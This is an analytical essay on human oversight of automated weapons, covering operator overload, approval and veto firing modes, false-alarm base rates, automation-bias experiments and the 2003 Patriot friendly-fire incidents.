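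The 70 per cent rule, which is meant to keep the operator's workload bearable, doesn't ensure that each target gets a judgment in time either. It would allow 28 guns, and 55 per cent of decisions would then take more than 30 seconds.

Removing guns has a limited effect because, in this model, 14 per cent of judgments are hard enough to take more than 30 seconds even when the operator starts at once. Halving the number of guns from twenty to ten cuts late decisions from 37 to 22 per cent, while halving the average judgment time cuts them to 5 per cent. A better camera or a clearer display might make judgments that fast. Ordering the operator to hurry might too, but it would make the judgments worse. Doubling the time available, for example by placing sensors farther out, would cut late decisions to 14 per cent.

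#### What the model assumes

The M/M/1 model assumes that alarms arrive independently, at a steady average rate. In the model, the operator judges them one at a time in order of arrival, and no alarm leaves the queue unjudged, even after its deadline has passed. Judgment times follow an exponential distribution, in which short judgments are the most common and a few are very long. The model also assumes that the operator never gets tired, hurries or overlooks an alarm.

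Some of these assumptions exaggerate the delays. If every judgment took exactly 15 seconds, 18 per cent of decisions would take more than 30 seconds with twenty guns, and 47 per cent with thirty. Discarding expired alarms would also shorten the queue for the rest. Other assumptions understate the delays, above all that the operator notices every alarm immediately, which Cummings and Mitchell's participants did not do. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the fact that delays grow much faster than utilisation.

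### When alarms arrive together

In practice, alarms often share a cause. A storm, a herd of deer or a coordinated attack can set off every sensor along a fence. If six alarms arrive at once and each judgment takes 15 seconds, the operator finishes the first after 15 seconds, the second after 30 and the last after 90. With a 30-second limit, the operator can judge only two of the six in time.

Average utilisation can hide this completely. If those were the only alarms in an hour, they would take up 90 seconds of the operator's time, or 2.5 per cent. A staffing plan based on hourly averages would show the operator as almost idle, even though two thirds of the decisions would come too late.

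Three operators could judge all six alarms in time, two each, so the base needs enough operators for the largest burst of alarms it expects. An attacker can make that burst larger, perhaps by sending a few cheap drones or stray dogs towards different parts of the fence just before the real attack. A single operator could finish all six alarms within the limit by spending five seconds on each, but that is too short if a proper judgment takes 15 seconds. The time limit is often shorter against mortar bombs, when an operator may have time for only one judgment.

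### What overload does in each mode

Four of the six alarms have now passed the time limit without a judgment, so those four guns hold their fire in approval mode and fire without human review in veto mode. If the six targets are three attackers and three farmers, and the operator correctly judges two chosen at random, those two will on average be one attacker and one farmer. The operator's work is the same in both modes, but approval mode then lets two attackers through and harms no farmers, while veto mode stops all three attackers and shoots two farmers.

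Douer and Meyer (2018) note in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that, without time pressure, the modes differ only in whether firing or stopping requires an action. The choice of mode therefore matters most when the operator is overloaded.

A commander has most reason to switch from approval to veto during a mass attack, because approval mode may let many attackers through and veto mode will stop more of them. But the operator is then least able to veto anything, so the switch comes close to fully automatic fire.

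Veto mode also makes overload harder to detect afterwards. In approval mode, expired requests in the log show that the operator did not answer in time. In veto mode, an engagement that the operator considered and allowed can look the same in the log as one the operator never saw. To tell them apart, the system would have to record whether the operator opened the camera picture and how long it stayed on screen.

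### Why most alarms may be false

The reliability of an alarm depends on how rare attackers are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose the software examines 100,000 moving objects, of which one in 1,000 is hostile, and flags 99 per cent of the hostile objects and 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

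Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. The detector's error rate is just 1 per cent, but harmless objects are so common that its few mistakes about them outnumber its correct alarms by ten to one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

To make half the alarms real, the detector would have to flag only one harmless object in 1,000 instead of one in 100. A seller could truthfully advertise the original detector as 99 per cent accurate, and an operator who heard only that number would probably trust an alarm far too much.

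The operator has to correct the software's mistakes without rejecting its correct alarms. An operator who approved every alarm would fire at 999 harmless objects for every 99 hostile ones. One who rejected every alarm would be right 91 per cent of the time but let every attacker through, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

Even a fairly good operator, who approves 90 per cent of the real alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones, will fire at about 89 hostile objects and 100 harmless ones, so more than half of the engagements are still wrong. An operator as accurate as the detector, who approves 99 per cent of real alarms and 1 per cent of false ones, will fire at about 98 hostile objects and 10 harmless ones. Both calculations assume that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is unlikely if both rely on the same blurred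 image.

Judging 999 false alarms at 15 seconds each takes more than four hours. If engineers halved the rate of false alarms without making the software miss more attackers, the total number of alarms would fall by 45 per cent, and utilisation with twenty guns would fall from 50 to about 27 per cent. Making the software less sensitive would also cut false alarms, but it would miss more threats, and the operator could not correct those misses because no alarm would appear on the screen.

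The proportion of real alarms changes with the situation. If one object in ten is hostile during a raid, about 92 per cent of the same detector's alarms are real. Operators who have learned over months of quiet nights that alarms are usually false could reject real ones during a raid. They can just as easily make the opposite error after an attack, when they expect another and start approving alarms caused by residents returning home.

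### How much an operator changes the outcome

Even with enough time, an operator may simply repeat the software's decision. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures how much the operator adds. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that never varies has none. When an outcome *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

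For a weapon, *X* is the operator's choice to engage or abort, and *Y* is the software's classification of the object as a target or as harmless. The operator's share of causal responsibility is:

Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the software's classification is known. The operator's share is therefore zero if the classification always predicts the choice, and 100 per cent if it gives no clue to the choice.

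Suppose the software classifies 50 of 100 objects as targets and 50 as harmless, and the operator agrees with it in 45 cases out of each 50. The operator then engages 50 objects, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. Once the classification is known, the operator's choice is 90 per cent predictable, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The operator's share is therefore 47 per cent. If the operator agrees in 49 cases out of each 50, the share falls to 14 per cent, even though the operator still has the final say on all 100 objects.

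An operator may have good reason to agree so often. Douer and Meyer model the person and the software as two detectors, each with its own information and its own sensitivity, which is the ability to tell targets from harmless objects. They measure sensitivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for the two kinds of object. A rational operator gives more weight to the better detector. The operator's share drops below 20 per cent when the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the software is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor.

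These results assume that the operator and the software's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, the operator's share rises even when the software is much better at telling targets apart. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, the share can rise from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An operator who thinks killing a farmer is far worse than missing an attacker has good reason to reject alarms from software designed to miss as few attackers as possible.

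Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because they assign someone a role without ensuring that this person affects the outcome. They also warn that this person may take the blame for harm they did little to cause. Their argument is strong where the operator sees only what the software provides, but weaker where the operator has separate information, such as a phone call from a farmer who needs to cross the field. Douer and Meyer later tested the model in two laboratory experiments and found that its predictions correlated strongly with people's behaviour (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

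### Why the measure is not a measure of blame

ResQu measures causal influence, which Douer and Meyer distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. A high score does not show good judgment, since an operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. An operator who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score zero, because the software's classification would still predict every choice.

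The score is also an average over many engagements, so it can obscure the most important one. Suppose the software classifies 500 objects as targets and 500 as harmless, and the operator overrules it only once, to stop a gun from firing at a school bus. The operator's share is then about 1 per cent, even though that veto may be the best reason for having an operator.

The model ignores time, so it gives misleading results when applied to an overloaded operator. The operator in the earlier example agreed with the software in 45 out of each 50 cases. If overload now prevents that operator from judging half the cases, chosen at random, the effect depends on the mode. In veto mode, the software's decision stands in the unjudged cases, and the operator's share falls from 47 to 29 per cent. In approval mode, the gun does not fire without an answer, so failing to answer looks like disagreement with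 the software. The operator's share rises to 79 per cent, although the operator makes only half as many judgments.

The calculation also assumes that the operator is rational and knows how reliable the software is, and that conditions don't change. All of these assumptions may fail when a base is attacked for the first time.

Moral responsibility does not have to add up to 100 per cent. An operator who recognises a farmer on the screen and approves the shot anyway is fully to blame, even if the software recommended it and the operator nearly always follows its advice. The software's share of the causal responsibility also includes decisions by people, such as the engineer who set the alarm threshold and the commander who put twenty guns under one operator. A low score for the operator is therefore a reason to examine those decisions.

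## Experiments on people who supervise many machines

The calculations above assume that an operator notices every alarm, takes about 15 seconds to judge it and corrects some of the software's mistakes. Experiments can test such assumptions because the researchers know which targets are hostile and can count the errors. The tasks in these experiments range from redirecting missiles to recognising the shape of a wing, so a finding that one person can handle twelve machines means little unless the reader knows what the person had to decide about each one.

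### Missiles and drones in simulators

An experiment with 42 US Navy personnel supports the 70 per cent limit on utilisation. Participants monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets, while also doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

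The missiles largely flew themselves. Participants had to match them to targets in time, but did not have to distinguish combatants from civilians. The figure of 12 missiles therefore cannot be used to estimate how many sentry guns one person can oversee, although the decline at 16 shows that people can reach their limit even when the machines need little steering.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether approval mode or veto mode works better. In one simulation, people searching for targets with several remotely operated vehicles did clearly better when the software asked for consent (approval mode) than when it acted unless stopped (veto mode) or when they controlled the vehicles by hand. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested four levels of automated support for a person supervising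 four drones, and veto mode did best on several measures. But in related work on supervising several drones, operators in veto mode showed signs of automation bias.

An operator in veto mode can score well by doing nothing. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, of which 95 are correct. A veto-mode operator who never looks at the screen lets all 100 go ahead, including the five mistakes, and gets 95 right. An operator in approval mode judges 80 of them perfectly before time runs out, and the gun holds fire on the other 20. If one of those 20 was a mistake, this operator gets 81 right. The score is lower, even though the operator prevented all five wrongful engagements, because the gun held fire on 19 real threats. An experiment that compares the modes has to report wrongful engagements and missed threats separately.

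The related work on drones also found that operators treated all probabilities alike when their display did not show uncertainty. On a base, an operator might treat a target that the software rates 55 per cent likely to be hostile the same as one it rates 95 per cent likely.

### Fifteen objects in two minutes

A recent Canadian experiment comes closer to the work of an operator in a base's control room. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), volunteers saw a simulated radar screen with 6, 9, 12 or 15 moving objects. They could click on an object to see details such as its speed, altitude, origin, weapons and identification response. They had two minutes to label every object hostile or harmless by following a printed decision tree. Someone who followed it perfectly would recognise 87 per cent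 of the hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile.

A simple model came within about ten percentage points of the measured results. It assumes that people need 12 seconds per object, so they finish ten in two minutes. At the end of each round, the computer labelled any unfinished objects more or less at random. With 15 objects, the model predicts that the share of hostile objects recognised falls to (10 × 0.87 + 5 × 0.5) / 15, or 75 per cent.

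A gun would not toss a coin. If its software had marked all 15 objects as targets, the fate of the five unfinished ones would depend on the mode. Applying the same model to each mode gives these results:

| What happens to unfinished objects | Hostile objects attacked | Harmless objects attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, as in the experiment | 75% | 20% |
| Approval mode: the gun holds fire | 58% | 3% |
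| Veto mode: the gun fires | 91% | 36% |

The operator judges ten objects equally well in every row. With ten objects or fewer, the figures would be 87 and 4.6 per cent in both modes.

The experiment probably overstates how fast people work, because Kaza and colleagues discarded the results of 10 of the 28 volunteers for finishing less than 55 per cent of the objects. Someone who worked steadily at 21 seconds per object would have been excluded. Some of the ten may not have been trying, and an army could select fast operators, but an army that did not would have slower people on some shifts.

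#### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In a second experiment, software examined 30 objects, labelled most of them itself and referred the others to a person. It chose which to refer by comparing the expected penalty for deciding alone with the expected penalty for asking the person. Kaza and colleagues set the penalty for calling a harmless object hostile at 8 and the penalty for missing a hostile one at 12.

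Suppose the software gives an object a 40 per cent chance of being hostile. Calling it hostile has an expected loss of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and calling it harmless has the same expected loss, 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. A person working at the decision tree's accuracy would have an expected loss of about 0.8, so referring the object to them is much better. If the software instead gives a 95 per cent chance, calling the object hostile has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 1.5 for the person, so referring it would make the expected result worse.

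In a test with 14 people, choosing objects in this way produced significantly lower costs than always referring seven, regardless of how doubtful each was. Participants judged the objects without seeing the software's assessment, which removed the most obvious cause of automation bias.

For a weapon, though, the method means that nobody checks the targets the software is most certain about, so a convincing false track would never reach the operator. How often this happens depends on the costs someone has entered. If firing at a harmless object had a cost of 200 instead of 8, the software's expected cost for the 95 per cent target would rise to 10 and the person's to only about 1.9, so the software would refer the target to the operator. The experiment's costs treat a missed threat as worse than a wrongful engagement, which may suit a rocket defence but is hard to justify for a gun aimed at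 people.

### Whether people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task had about 9,000 participants in nine countries. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. The researchers then usually gave them advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

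People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. The estimate for the last group is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

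A repeat of the experiment in May 2025 tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so their true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 12 per cent.

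The paper suggests that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The cadets were already much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before many people had used an AI chatbot, and came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy.

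The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of advice from sources described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 per cent from sources described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. Cadets who trusted the description were relying on the kind of claim a manufacturer might make, which would be sensible if independent tests supported the claim but dangerous otherwise.

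#### Whether people reject good advice

The same paper probably overstates how often participants rejected correct AI advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice, which would suggest that operators are more likely to ignore a useful warning than to obey a bad one. According to the paper, the 45 per cent figure covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials, and the paper counts almost the same number, 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which correct advice agreed with a correct first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting the advice.

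The experiment may have underestimated automation bias because participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at a base usually sees the software's label first. The advice was also wrong half the time, and a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. The experiment did not test what happens when the software raises no alarm, which is how an operator would miss an intruder.

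### Relying on an aid that may be wrong

In a virtual-reality experiment, participants had to decide from camouflage whether a soldier walking towards them was a friend or an enemy. When the patterns were easy to see, participants were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. When the soldiers were far away, participants were less cautious and seemed to rely more on an uncertain recommendation from software. Relying more on the software at a distance is reasonable if it has a better view, but if it uses the same blurred picture, people rely on it most when it is most likely to be wrong.

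Operators may also have trouble judging how good a system is, and may miss differences that are obvious to its designer. Researchers randomly assigned 22 drone operators to a target-identification system with high or low reliability. They expected the two groups to differ in how much they trusted it, but found no difference. The sample was small, and the researchers were mainly trying out a method.

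A rifle-mounted aid can identify friends by sending a signal to a device on another soldier's helmet, which replies if the soldier is a friend. A soldier who doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken device, so reliability matters a great deal. Suppose 90 of the 100 soldiers ahead are friends. If 10 per cent of their devices fail, nine friends and ten enemies don't reply, so a soldier who doesn't reply is an enemy only 53 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent fail, the figure is 92 per cent. In tests with a simulated aid of this kind, people adjusted their decisions more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

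Marking one target may also draw an operator's attention away from everyone else. In one experiment, 41 soldiers decided whether to shoot at targets that software had highlighted, and also had to respond whenever a civilian appeared at the edge of their view. A trial of a sentry gun could use the same method to test whether operators still notice a child a few metres from the highlighted person.

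### Who supervises a hundred robots

Some of the best-known trials of one person supervising many robots were part of OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of cheap ground vehicles and drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one team organised itself over five large field experiments. The team had a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's condition, a field operations officer and field support staff.

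The commander set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission went on, but did not directly command the swarm. The operator followed events, reported to the commander and suggested tactics. Counting only the operator would therefore greatly understate the number of people needed to run the swarm. An army that replaced forty guards with one operator might also need people to repair turrets, change batteries and check cameras that had stopped working.

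Steering a swarm also takes far less of an operator's time than judging a hundred targets. A person can send 100 robots around a building with one order, because the robots work out their own routes. If each robot then found a person inside and the operator spent 15 seconds on each decision, the decisions would take 25 minutes in total.

The number of active machines on a base can also change suddenly, but many experiments keep it fixed. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines such changes, drawing on research into hysteresis, in which performance depends on a person's earlier workload as well as the present one. An operator who handles six alarms well during a busy hour may do worse when the same six come after a quiet spell at night. However, one earlier study found that changes between low and high workload can improve performance on several tasks at once.

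### Long quiet watches

On most nights the operator has too little to do, and one result is declining vigilance. Psychologists began to study this during the Second World War, when radar operators missed faint signals. They found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, often within the first half hour. Longer training does little to prevent this, but a break or a change of task can help. A sentry gun's software does not have this problem, which is a good argument for letting it do the searching. But the operator still has to watch for the software's failures, which are rarer and harder to see than the intruders a human guard once looked for.

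The other failure can affect someone who is wide awake. In simulated baggage checks, people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. They seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is partly rational.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the average reading for a hostile object is two standard deviations above the average for a harmless one. If half of all objects are hostile, an operator makes the fewest mistakes by labelling as hostile every object that reads more than one standard deviation above the harmless average. This catches 84 per cent of hostile objects. If only one object in 100 is hostile, and the operator's eyesight and the camera are unchanged, the best threshold rises by ln(99)/2, to about 3.3 standard deviations, and the operator catches only 10 per cent of hostile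 objects.

Real operators may not shift their threshold so far, and they should not, because missing an attacker is much worse than checking a fox. If a miss counts as 99 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold returns to one standard deviation. A commander can encourage operators to use a lower threshold by making it clear that nobody will be punished for false alarms. This is sensible when an alarm only leads to a closer look. When an alarm leads directly to fire, a low threshold means that more people who pose no threat will be killed, so the threshold for firing should be higher than the threshold for looking.

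A supervisor could also insert recorded intruders into the camera pictures so that operators see targets more often. This would need great care on a console that controls a live gun, because the gun must be unable to fire during a test, and an operator who has seen many planted intruders may mistake a real one for another test.

### Feeling responsible for a bad outcome

An operator can feel responsible for an outcome that nobody could have prevented. *Don't blame me* (2026) created this situation with videos of drone flights. When a flight became critical, a sound signalled participants to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared, though in some conditions the software had disabled several of them. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, even though some looked plausible.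 Participants then rated moral responsibility.

Disabling some of the options resembles what targeting software does when it offers an operator one recommended shot. Every participant also experiences a bad outcome, whereas an operator on a quiet base may go years without one. The design measures how people assign responsibility after they have failed, not whether they would have chosen well if a good option had existed.

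Douer and Meyer tested their measure of causal responsibility in the laboratory and also asked participants how responsible they felt. The answers broadly matched the measure, so people who added little to the software's decision tended to know it. This somewhat eases the worry that operators deceive themselves about their contribution, but an operator who feels unimportant might stop looking.

### Comparing the remedies

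Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they can backfire. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make people question the software's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A label such as "rifle, 91 per cent" mostly repeats the software's conclusion, whereas an enlarged picture of the person's hands and the previous ten seconds of video give the operator evidence to check.

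Displaying the system's confidence has better support, since people used the rifle aid more appropriately when they knew its reliability. But the displayed figure helps only if it is accurate in the conditions where the gun is used. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on a test range may do much worse in fog. Even an accurate figure may do little to persuade people with little trust in AI, who paid less attention in Horowitz and Kahn's survey to how well tested a particular system was.

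A forced delay slows decisions much less if it sets a minimum time than if it adds a pause to every decision. In the earlier queue model with twenty guns, adding a five-second pause to every judgment raises the share of decisions that take more than 30 seconds from 37 to about 61 per cent. Locking the fire button for the first five seconds affects only judgments that would have taken less than five seconds, and raises the average judgment from 15 seconds to less than 16. However, the operator may simply wait for the lock to open instead of using the time to think. The lock is also suitable only for guns aimed at people, because a mortar fired from nearby leaves about five seconds for the whole decision.

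Training operators with deliberate software errors is promising, though the West Point comparison does not test it. A proper trial would randomly assign operators to practise with or without planted errors, then compare how many in each group caught the next error. If the software is wrong in half of the practice cases but in only one of 100 on duty, operators may learn to reject correct warnings. They also need practice cases in which the software fails to raise an alarm.

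A second operator can check the first one's judgment but can also mislead them. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers after about 24 per cent of the advice from well-trained human analysts. This was true even of participants who had made no mistakes during practice. The researchers had again chosen at random whether the advice was right. Two people provide a better check if each records a judgment before hearing the other's. The extra staff are probably worth the cost for any weapon that can kill a person on foot.

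### What laboratories leave out

Researchers often remove fatigue from experiments on purpose, because it makes results harder to interpret. Kaza and colleagues invited participants to rest after each of 24 two-minute rounds, which totalled 48 minutes of work, whereas a guard shift lasts eight to twelve hours. Late in a night shift, people who labelled ten objects in two minutes might label fewer, or still label ten but make more mistakes.

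The experiments also leave out pressure from commanders. An operator in a control room may have a superior asking why the gun has not fired, or may remember a colleague whom the army punished for letting someone through. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such an order may make the same mistakes that automation bias would produce, even without being biased. Training the operator would not prevent these mistakes, because the order causes them. Experiments with whole teams could test the effect of command pressure, for example by having a senior officer demand faster decisions halfway through.

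Fear and real deaths are much harder to reproduce in an experiment. The Canadian volunteers received 25 dollars, the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks, and neither group had friends' lives at stake. A real operator could approve shots too quickly for fear of losing friends in the barracks, or hesitate too long for fear of killing a farmer. The balance might also change after an operator first kills the wrong person and returns to the console the next night.

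## What accident investigations found

The crews in accident reports feared for their lives, unlike laboratory volunteers, and their mistakes killed people. The most detailed cases concern Patriot, an American missile system that defends bases and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

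*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two settings. The semi-automatic setting is a form of approval mode, and the automatic setting is a form of veto mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after 2003.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft. However, crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, and this exception led to the first loss.

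### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend from about 5,500 metres when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a board of inquiry that had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

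The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a friendly reply to its radio query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria, and the crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

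An encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. The battery queried the aircraft but got no answer, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power. The cockpit did not display every such failure, so the navigator could check the switches and find nothing wrong. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, though, a query using this code would have gone unanswered too.

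The crew had about a minute to decide, four times the 15 seconds per judgment assumed in the earlier calculations, and only one urgent track to judge. But the army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at identifying false alarms. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew could have avoided the mistake by waiting. But they believed a missile was aimed at them, which gave them a strong reason to fire early.

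A better picture of the airspace might have made the crew more willing to wait. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, and its account says that the crew launched the missile.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft's fault. It concluded that the transponder's failure caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes and also faulted planners for publishing the return route without considering the positions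 of the Patriot batteries. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because some transponders will fail in any war with thousands of flights.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could then classify a track as a threat, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This effectively required human approval for a weapon that would otherwise fire unless an operator stopped it.

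On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

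Patriot's newer missile uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. Hawley believes the seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. This account is plausible, but the Defense Science Board warns that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

Under the new procedure, a single switch both made a launcher ready and gave it permission to fire. A separate command to release fire against a particular track would have avoided the confusion. Operators would not have had to aim or guide the missile, a task Hawley considers too complex and too fast for them when the target is a ballistic missile.

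Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. If they all relied on the same false track, their agreement was weak evidence that the identification was correct.

An army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the army had trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

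### The F-16 that fired back

In the third incident, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery's radar after the system had targeted the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The Defense Science Board reported that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile site. The cockpit warning correctly indicated that a radar had locked on to the jet, but it could not show whose radar it was.

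Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct", but they had at least one problem in common. Neither the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado nor the F-16 pilot could establish in time that the other side was friendly. The F-16 incident also suggests that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft more often than the two aircraft losses show, because the battery's mistake might never have become public if the pilot had simply flown away.

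### Why crews trusted Patriot

Hawley traces the crews' trust to engineers' decision, decades before the war, to adapt Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could use broad rules because almost any other risk was acceptable compared with missing a warhead. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where Hawley found its rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

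Upgrades from 1988 allowed Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which requires more automation. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and the army came home very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Scharre's description of the person who made the decision about the Tornado as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

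In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode. After the war, a specialist from the army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The army's laboratory didn't publish a version until 2005, so outsiders have to rely on Hawley and the specialist for what the original contained. Hawley himself believes only that specialists can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with automation, not when they will happen or how many there will be.

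The commander of the army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make operators vigilant at the right time. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to demand constant vigilance, and when something goes wrong, operators first have to work out what is happening. He says that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that he no longer knows what adequate training would be.

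More hours of the old training would probably not have been enough. Before the war, crews practised fixed drills, and the army treated a successful drill as proof that they were ready. Hawley wants training to include difficult cases that teach operators when to trust the system and when to check it. After 2003, the army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

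Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Tests are valuable evidence because they include the engagements that went well, which are missing from accident files. But he gives no figures, so it is impossible to say whether the new training had made mistakes rarer.

### USS Vincennes and correct data

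In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them like an attacking fighter, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that it was climbing. At one point, Bode and Watts mistakenly write that the instruments correctly showed a descent.

The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and its designers had left that judgment to people. A long-range radar was supposed to give the crew time to identify aircraft, but the ship was close to an Iranian airfield and lost most of that advantage. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

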